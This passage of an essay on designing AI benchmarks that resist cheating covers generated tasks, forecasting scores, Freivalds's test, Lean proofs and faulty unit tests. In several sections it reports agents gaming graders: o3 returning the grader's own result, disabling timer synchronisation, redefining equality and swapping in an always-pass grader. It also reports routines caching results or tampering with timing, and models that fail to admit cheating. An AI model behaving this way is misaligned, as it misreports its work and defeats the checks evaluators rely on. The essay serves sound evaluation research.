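| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Claude Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about 8% on flags but by about 31% on valid successes. The flags that did not count as valid successes, 69 for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5, were genuine. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that agents had usually noticed a more powerful bug nearby while studying the intended one and switched to it. In rarer cases, the agent decided that the intended bug was unusable and searched the program for another.

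Whether these extra flags should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator assessing how dangerous a model is would want to include them, because finding and exploiting an unlisted bug takes skill. Wang and colleagues call them an important sign of capability, but leave them out of the main score to compare agents on the same bugs. A reconstructed flag would deserve no credit on either measure.

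The judge also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues had two experts label a sample of successful runs, then tested the judge on 58 of them. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug in each of the other two. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Claude Mythos Preview. If that judge wrongly accepts unrelated exploits at the rate in the sample (2 of 28, or about 7%), around five of the 157 successes are invalid, which would not change the ranking.

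According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents wrongly expected to face this judge. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen a reconstructed flag, because they thought the scorer would check where the flag first appeared in the record. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. No judge was running, so the default seed was enough to defeat the grader.

A fresh flag also doesn't make the task new. Some of the Linux tasks come from a Google programme that publishes working exploits and detailed explanations, so a model may have learned how to solve them in training, even though it couldn't have seen the flags. Wang and colleagues ask the judge to reject copies of known public exploits, and they limit the agents' network access to software installation.

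CVE-Bench shows how a secret can also make grading stricter. In nine tasks, the agent has to make a website's database run a hidden command. The original grader checked for a particular word in the database's log, which an agent could put there without the command running. The revised grader requires data from a specific column instead. Zhu and colleagues report that success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

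### Generating whole tasks

A seed can also produce the question. The Tidewater author could write a program that picks a harbour, a date and one of eight ways to break the library's handling of time zones. The program would run the correct library to get the expected time, insert the error, check that the broken version returns something different, and give the broken code to the agent.

If every run uses a new secret seed, there is no fixed list of answers to leak. But the correct library works as an answer key for every task the program can make. If that library is on GitHub, an agent with network access can download it and compare it with the version in the task. Generating tasks from public code still requires isolation.

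A long seed also can't add variety that the program doesn't have. With 200 harbours, 365 dates and eight kinds of error, the program can make

200 × 365 × 8 = 584,000

different tasks, or about 19 bits' worth. Most of that variety is superficial, because there are only eight errors to repair. A model that has practised all eight has to recognise which one it is facing, a choice worth three bits. Under the open-design rule, developers may have the task generator as well, so they can make as many practice tasks as they like. The resulting score can be an honest measure of skill at those eight repairs and still say little about the next bug a user reports.

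Difficulty can vary from one seed to the next. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the program draws 100 tasks that are equally likely to be either. The number of easy tasks has a standard deviation of 5, and each easy task that replaces a hard one adds 0.8 points to the expected score. The draw alone therefore gives the score a standard deviation of 4 points. If two equally good models get separate draws, the gap between their expected scores has a standard deviation of almost 6 points.

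An evaluator can reduce this effect by fixing how many tasks of each kind appear, or remove it by giving every model the same tasks. But shared tasks must stay secret until the last model has finished, which makes them an ordinary private test set until then. An evaluator who adds models a year later must either reuse the old tasks or compare scores on different ones.

### Answers the grader calculates

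When a grader calculates the right answer during scoring, the benchmark's files may contain no answers. The agent's code can still get the answer if it runs in the same program as the grader, as o3's did when it returned the grader's own result in METR's 2025 test. That submission also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor, so it appeared to do the work almost instantly.

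In other runs, o3 tampered with the grading itself. In one, it redefined equality inside the shared program so that any output matched the expected one. In another, it replaced the grading function with one that always reported success. A grader that shares a program with the model's code therefore needs protection for its comparison and its clock as well as its answer.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR thinks that seeing the whole scoring function on RE-Bench may have given the model the idea of bypassing it and made this easier to do, though the tasks were also harder and the agent software was different.

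Hiding the scoring function may well reduce the number of attempts to bypass it, but an agent that finds out how it works can bypass it just as easily. To test how much protection hiding provides, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave leading models only the task descriptions from five command-line benchmarks. The models could still cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%.

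More recent benchmarks have tried to catch these tricks automatically. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) asks agents to write fast routines for graphics processors, like the one in o3's task. Its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total). The most common trick, found in 259 submissions, was using lower numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, and 100 moved work to where the timer didn't measure it.

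In 67 of the rejected submissions, the routine calculated the right results during the grader's correctness check, saved them, and returned the saved copy when the grader timed it. These routines never needed the grader's answer, so moving the expected results to another machine would not have caught them, but timing them on new inputs would have. The 14.5% includes only what the checks detected, so the true share may be higher.

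*CANN Bench* (2026), which tests similar routines on another kind of AI chip, includes its defences in the benchmark's specification. A submission gets credit for speed only if the grader can check the output and confirm that the submitted routine did the measured work. Changing the inputs is optional. These priorities make sense because new inputs stop a routine from replaying old results but don't stop it from calling an existing library to do the work.

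An evaluator can also avoid having an answer available while the agent's code runs:

1. The agent hands in its final code, which it can no longer change.
2. The evaluator draws new inputs from a secret random seed.
3. A separate machine runs the code on those inputs, copies out the results and shuts down.
4. The grader then calculates the right results and compares them.

For Tidewater, the evaluator would choose harbours and dates after the agent had finished, collect the agent's times, and only then run the maintainer's repaired function. 06:12 would not be in memory while the agent's code was running. The order matters more than deleting answers afterwards, because deleting a value doesn't always erase it from memory.

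The evaluator still has to hide the maintainer's function from the agent, since GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code of this kind in METR's tests. The function would help an agent more than any single answer would.

Detecting cheating afterward doesn't fully correct the measurement. When METR excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts from its estimate of how long a task the model can complete, it lost all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

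Evaluators can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, either. When METR showed o3 its own plan to copy the grader's answer and asked whether this followed the user's intention, o3 said no ten times out of ten. But several newer models tested by the UK's AISI did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting benchmarks ask about events that haven't happened. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the best-known of these benchmarks and restricts it to questions with "no known answer at the time of submission". An agent can search the whole web without finding the answers, so no isolation is needed to protect them.

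The protection fails if somebody learns the outcome early. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a typical question from it: how many vehicles will Tesla deliver in the first quarter of 2026? Tesla knows the number before announcing it, so forecasts on such a question should close before the quarter ends, not just before the announcement.

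ForecastBench draws 500 questions for each round. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. The main score for a single forecast is the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

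ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate at making predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

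FutureEval gives a more recent comparison of people and AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the 2026 results.

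### Delay and noise

A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, though provisional results on dataset questions arrive after about ten. Waiting for answers also limits which questions the benchmark can include, since nobody can use a question about 2035 to choose between this year's models.

Evaluators who don't want to wait for future events can test a model on past ones and block its access to later information. But the answers then already exist and can leak. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a test of this kind in which an AI system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111. Leaked information affected 1.65% of the system's search results. The scores are so close that even a few leaks could affect the comparison.

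Noise is a bigger problem for the live version. The superforecasters' results come from a single round in July 2024, and the newest models have not answered any of those questions. To compare them, ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a forecaster who beats the market gets a negative number.

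*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, puts Cassi's adjusted score at −0.0220 and the superforecasters' at −0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. But the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions, and its 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. If other questions are about as noisy, confirming a difference that small would take roughly 1,500 questions for each side.

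When a benchmark's questions change, its published numbers also become hard to compare over time. ForecastBench converts its scores to an index where higher is better. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far.

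### What a forecast score measures

Even a benchmark with no answers to steal can reward something other than the ability it is meant to measure. ForecastBench's main leaderboard includes systems that receive the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. That price is often a very good estimate of the answer.

Dominus calculated that a system that repeated this price would score 70.93 on the index. About three-quarters of leaderboard entries score no higher. The benchmark's own baseline models typically score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is little better than always answering 50%. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

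Using the market price isn't cheating, since the benchmark supplies it and the superforecasters had it too. A forecast close to that price also doesn't prove that the system copied it. But a high index score is weak evidence of independent judgement unless readers know what score copying the price would have produced. Dominus recommends that the leaderboard show that figure.

The questions may be narrow. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the template-written dataset questions in May, before they did on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on dataset questions because it helps to look up data and work out how often something usually happens. It considers market questions a better test in some ways because they often require judgement about unusual events.

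Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that many market questions are no different, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can settle from climate data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the example supports its point. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old results.

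Some useful questions can never be settled by waiting to see what happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI systems are at least as good as the best humans on traditional questions and wants to know how they do on other kinds. One of his examples is how a Democratic victory in the next US election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. After the election, an evaluator can see whether the market crashes under the party that won, but not what would have happened under the other.

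## Checking answers without a stored key

Nobody can grade a forecast until the event has happened. Some other tasks have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, so a program can grade a response within seconds without a stored answer. An agent that reads every file on the evaluator's machine will find no answer to copy.

### Factoring and other searches

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Suppose a benchmark asks for two numbers that multiply to 1,022,117. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 169 divisions to find the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, but checking it takes one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly as the numbers get longer. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a millisecond, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover well-chosen primes of that size from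 their product.

An evaluator can create a factoring task by multiplying two random primes and then deleting them. The grader needs only the product, which is in the question, so the evaluator can publish all the grader's code and still satisfy the open-design rule. The code still has to be correct. If the product is 1,022,117 and the code checks only that the two submitted numbers multiply to it, an agent can get full marks by submitting 1 and 1,022,117.

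In their blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users. There are far too many sets to try.

Nobody has proved that such searches have to be slow. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT (a puzzle about satisfying many short logical conditions at once) must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows somewhat more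 slowly, as Fortnow and Gasarch explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Aaronson writes in *Every call* (2026) that it would be "astonishing good luck" if every current cryptographic protocol survived the new AI mathematicians.

An agent that invented a fast factoring method during a test would deserve its score, and the evaluator would only need harder tasks, even though the same method would be a disaster for a bank. A more ordinary problem is that factoring measures little, because an agent with a command line can run a standard factoring program on short numbers, and every agent fails on long enough ones.

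### Freivalds's test

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, makes up most of the work in running an AI model. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed product:

1. The agent hands in a matrix C and claims that AB = C.
2. The grader picks a random vector *r*, a column of *n* zeros and ones.
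3. The grader calculates B*r* and multiplies the result by A. Separately, it calculates C*r*.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they agree, the grader tries again with a new vector.

Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, because the grader never multiplies two matrices together.

Take a small example, in which a semicolon starts a new row:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], so AB = [4 6; 10 12].

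Suppose the agent submits C = [4 6; 10 13], which has one wrong entry. If *r* is (1, 1), then A(B*r*) = (10, 22) but C*r* = (10, 23), so the grader rejects C. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10) and the grader misses the error, because the zero in *r* leaves the second column of C out of the calculation.

No wrong matrix can escape more than half the time. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has an entry *d* that isn't zero, say in column *j*. When the grader multiplies that row by *r*, it gets

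d·rⱼ + s,

where *s* comes from the other entries in the row. Whatever *s* is, this sum can't be zero both when rⱼ = 0 and when rⱼ = 1. A random choice between the two therefore exposes the error at least half the time. After 20 independent trials, a wrong product survives with a probability of at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is below one in a million. A correct product always passes.

For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 trials of Freivalds's test take about 6 billion multiplications, while the schoolbook method of multiplying takes a trillion. Faster ways of multiplying exist in theory. Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts how OpenAI brought the number of steps down to roughly n^2.25 in October, and then proved in November that no arithmetic circuit (a calculation built from basic arithmetic steps) can do better. Freivalds's test needs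 about n² steps, so for large enough matrices, checking a product takes fewer steps than computing it with any such circuit. For factoring, a similar gap between checking and solving is only an assumption.

The grader has to draw its vectors after the agent submits C, because an agent that knew the vector would be (1, 0) could submit the wrong matrix above and pass. The vectors serve as a temporary secret key, and the evaluator can publish everything else.

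Checking answers without a stored key would have helped with tasks like the one in which o3 found the grader's expected result in memory. If the task is to write a graphics-processor routine that multiplies matrices, a grader can use Freivalds's test to check the product without calculating it, so the grader has no copy for the routine to return. The clock that times the routine would still need protection. Graphics processors also round their results, so the grader has to accept small differences, and a routine could pass while gaining speed by using less precision than the task requires.

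### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof can also be hard to find but easy to check, if someone writes it in enough detail. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently prove any theorem whose formal proof wasn't too long.

Lean is a programming language for writing such formal proofs. The author states a theorem in Lean's notation and supplies a proof. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a university course text, explains that Lean turns a proof written in either of its two main styles into a single long expression. A core program called the kernel then checks that the expression proves the theorem from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry",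 but Lean then reports the proof as incomplete.

Lean's kernel doesn't compare a proof with a model answer, so an unfamiliar valid proof passes as easily as a textbook one. But it checks the proof only against the statement the author typed. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number that is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

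A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove it and the failure would lead someone to look at it again. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would correctly accept a trivial proof.

Adding axioms is another way to make a proof pass easily. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a Lean package advertised as a machine-verified proof that P and NP are different. According to its description, it adds two axioms that are classical results with published proofs. Lean accepts both without proof, so it has verified only that the conclusion follows if they are true as written. Fortnow and Gasarch still described the problem as open in December 2026.

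A tool called Comparator deals with both problems. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, the evaluator writes a challenge file that states the theorem, leaves the proof blank, and lists the axioms a proof may use. The agent supplies a solution file, and Comparator checks that it proves the evaluator's theorem and not a similar one the agent wrote. Comparator can also run the proof through a second, independent kernel, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index. People still have to read the challenge file, but it can be short even when the proof is enormous.

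### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a matrix. For the matrix [a b; c d], they are

determinant = ad − bc,

permanent = ad + bc.

For larger matrices, too, the permanent is the determinant without its minus signs. We can calculate determinants quickly, but Valiant conjectured that we can't do the same for permanents using only additions and multiplications. This conjecture, called VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Proving it wouldn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computer programs may be more powerful than calculations of this kind.

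The two companies proved different bounds. Fortnow and Gasarch's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's. The number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n*-by-*n* permanent is at least

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)),

for some positive constant *c* and large enough *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's is therefore stronger, but both grow faster than any polynomial in *n*, which is all that the conjecture requires.

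No grader could have compared these proofs with a reference solution, because none existed. If there had been one with the stronger bound, a model judge might have marked the weaker proof wrong for not matching it. Lean needs only the statement of the conjecture to check a proof, and it accepts both proofs. Aaronson writes that he understood little of the arguments at first, but that the Lean versions certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require.

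*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof runs to 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. To confirm that it proves the conjecture, a reader only needs to read the final theorem and the definitions it relies on, such as those of the permanent and of an algebraic calculation. Lean checks the rest.

### Who reads the statement

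Reading the statement can be a big job. An AI company called Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that someone would have to check to be sure the statement is right. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had managed to prove it. That reasoning works because a wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong, and so impossible to prove, but it wouldn't work if a mistake had made the statement too easy to prove.

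A Lean file may also prove something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI's release of mathematical papers in October 2026 included 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper proves a 1960 algebra conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI's Lean proof against the exponential time hypothesis also gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does.

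A model can help compare a printed proof with its Lean version. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper on the exponential time hypothesis, which explains that AI models compared the two proofs and that this was "not a mechanical check". Lean's kernel checks the proof's steps, but a model judges whether the Lean statement matches the paper. An evaluator can avoid relying on that judgement by writing the formal statement before the test and grading only the formal proof of it.

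### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

VP ≠ VNP would have been an ideal benchmark task in one respect, because no agent could have looked up the proof. An evaluator can build a benchmark from such problems and publish every file without giving away any answers. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, for example, is a public collection of conjectures stated in Lean.

OpenAI carried out a very large test of this kind before its October release. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, writes that the company tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems. It spent about three hours of computing on average for each problem solved. Fortnow and Gasarch's *Open No More* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, so the success rate was about

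372 / 4,000 = 9.3%.

The solved problems included the Unique Games Conjecture (on how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems) but not P versus NP.

Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, so experts have to read the others. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

As a benchmark score, 9.3% is hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems any model could have solved in the time allowed, so 100% may not be possible. The score also depends on which problems the company chose. And each problem works only once, as in First Proof. Suppose the next model solves 300 of the 3,628 that remain, or 8.3%. It may be much better than the first model, which failed on all of those. Giving the new model the full list wouldn't be fair either, since it might have read the published solutions.

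Evaluators can still compare two models directly if they test both before anyone publishes a solution. VP ≠ VNP comes close, since the companies released their proofs within hours of each other. But evaluators can't tell which model is better from one problem that both solved. They would need many unsolved problems of moderate difficulty.

### Unit tests

Most benchmarks can't use anything as strict as Lean. Coding benchmarks normally use unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. A Tidewater patch that only hard-coded 06:12 for one harbour on one date would pass the maintainer's test.

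The evaluator could instead check a property that every right answer must have. High tides usually come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. If one was at 18:47 on 26 October 2024, before the clocks went back, the next should be at about 06:12. The faulty program's 07:12 would put more than 13 hours between them. The evaluator could use this rule on any date without storing an expected time. But the rule is a weaker check than a stored time, because a program that made every tide three hours late would also pass.

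Unit tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI tried to prevent this when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI used their reviews to select 500. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI rechecked 138 of these that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported.

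| Finding | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails at the import, before its behavior is tested. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

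OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, have serious faults. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

Faulty tests also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model's training data included them.

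The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about SWE-Bench Pro, where engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones. OpenAI reports that the best score on that set had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if the model passed all 482 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed requirements that the instructions left out, found or remembered the original fix, or benefited from tests that accept incomplete work.

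### Simulations and model judges

A grader can test a response by simulating how it would perform. If an agent has to design a sea wall, the grader might simulate 1,000 storms and count how often the harbour floods. This requires no stored correct design, and the evaluator can generate new storms after the agent has finished. But the score is reliable only if the simulation is accurate. If the simulation leaves out erosion, an agent can get full marks with a wall that would wash away within two years.

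Essays, legal advice and research plans usually need a person or a model as judge. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a comparison of the two, though on a different task, finding faults in a benchmark. Investigator agents ran the code and looked through the project's files, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The biggest difference was in tests that were too lenient, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent process in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed many cases where incomplete work could pass, which is the mistake an evaluator would most want a judge to avoid.

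| Checker | What has to stay secret | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the factors | Nothing | The grader forgets to rule out 1 |
| Freivalds's test | The random vectors, until the agent submits | Luck, with odds below one in a million after 20 trials |
| Lean | Nothing | The statement is too easy, or the proof adds an axiom |
| Unit tests | The tests, during the run | The program handles only the tested inputs |
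| Simulation | The scenarios, until the agent submits | The response exploits a difference from the real world |
| Model judge | Any reference answer the judge uses | The judge overlooks an error or follows an instruction in the response |

### The checker as a target

When there is no stored answer to steal, an agent can get an undeserved pass only by fooling the checker. The agents in the July 2026 incident already focused more on the scorer than on solutions, and several of the flaws that BenchJack looks for are weaknesses in grading. Lean has weaknesses too. Xena notes that its kernel has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let a false theorem through. A Lean file can also run code while Lean is checking it. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of their online discussions, consider whether a solution file might alter the challenge file, and they recommend running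 the solution only in a sandbox. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code.

A checker is easier to defend than a hidden answer because anyone can look for mistakes in it. Thousands of tasks can share one proof-checking kernel, so it is worth studying carefully. After someone fixes a bug, evaluators can recheck all the old proofs and withdraw any that fail. If evaluators also use a second kernel, a false proof has to pass both.

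The statement to be proved is the weaker point, because every task needs its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof about the equations of fluid flow was narrower than the announcement had suggested. Lean had checked the proof correctly, but it couldn't check whether the announcement matched the proof.

Some mathematicians also object that trusting Lean replaces understanding with authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. The objection matters less for benchmarks, because grading requires checking whether a proof is valid, not understanding why. Outsiders can also repeat the check, although they may need a powerful computer. When Anthropic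 asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Valid answers that someone else found

A checker can confirm that an answer is right, but not whether the agent worked it out itself. An agent that copies the factors of 1,022,117 from a web page, or a Lean proof from a public library, gets the same score as one that found them on its own. The same is true of an agent that copies the Tidewater fix.

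A new result can still contain copying that is hard to recognise. In August 2026, OpenAI published machine-checked proofs of ten open problems. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the proofs, without citation. The proofs were still valid and the problems had been open, so whether the model deserves full credit depends on whether the benchmark claims to measure solving problems or having original ideas.

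When a program can generate the tasks, the evaluator can draw a new pair of primes or new matrices for each run, so nobody can have published the solution. This isn't possible with theorems or software bugs, which people have to find one at a time. For those, the evaluator has to either use unsolved problems or cut off the network, check the logs and accept that the model may have memorised an older solution.

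### Subjects with no cheap check

The hardest objection to answer is that most human work can't be checked as easily as a factorization. No program can confirm an explanation of why the Western Roman Empire fell, or decide whether a frail patient should have an operation. Checking such an answer properly may take an expert as long as writing one.

An evaluator can check parts of an answer without a stored key. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited book, or that a dose is below the safe maximum. But an essay can quote accurately throughout and still draw a foolish conclusion, and a model that learns what the program checks may concentrate on that. Waiting for the outcome helps a little in medicine, but an evaluator can't tell from one death whether the operation was a mistake. Judging that would take many similar cases, and preferably a randomised trial.

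The usual alternative is to have experts grade the answers. OpenAI points to its GDPVal benchmark, for which specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each response as a whole. The company calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. It still leaves material to keep secret, including the tasks and any notes reviewers use on what a good response contains.

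Answers can be easily checked in a growing range of subjects, at least in mathematics. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, October 2026) used a simple claim about running time to show how hard it can be to put an obvious fact into Lean. Before the post went up, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a much harder theorem of the same general kind, and a note added to the post suggested that readers might ignore it. Nothing similar has happened for history, where more formal detail wouldn't remove the difficulty, because two good historians can agree on every document and still disagree about what caused a war.
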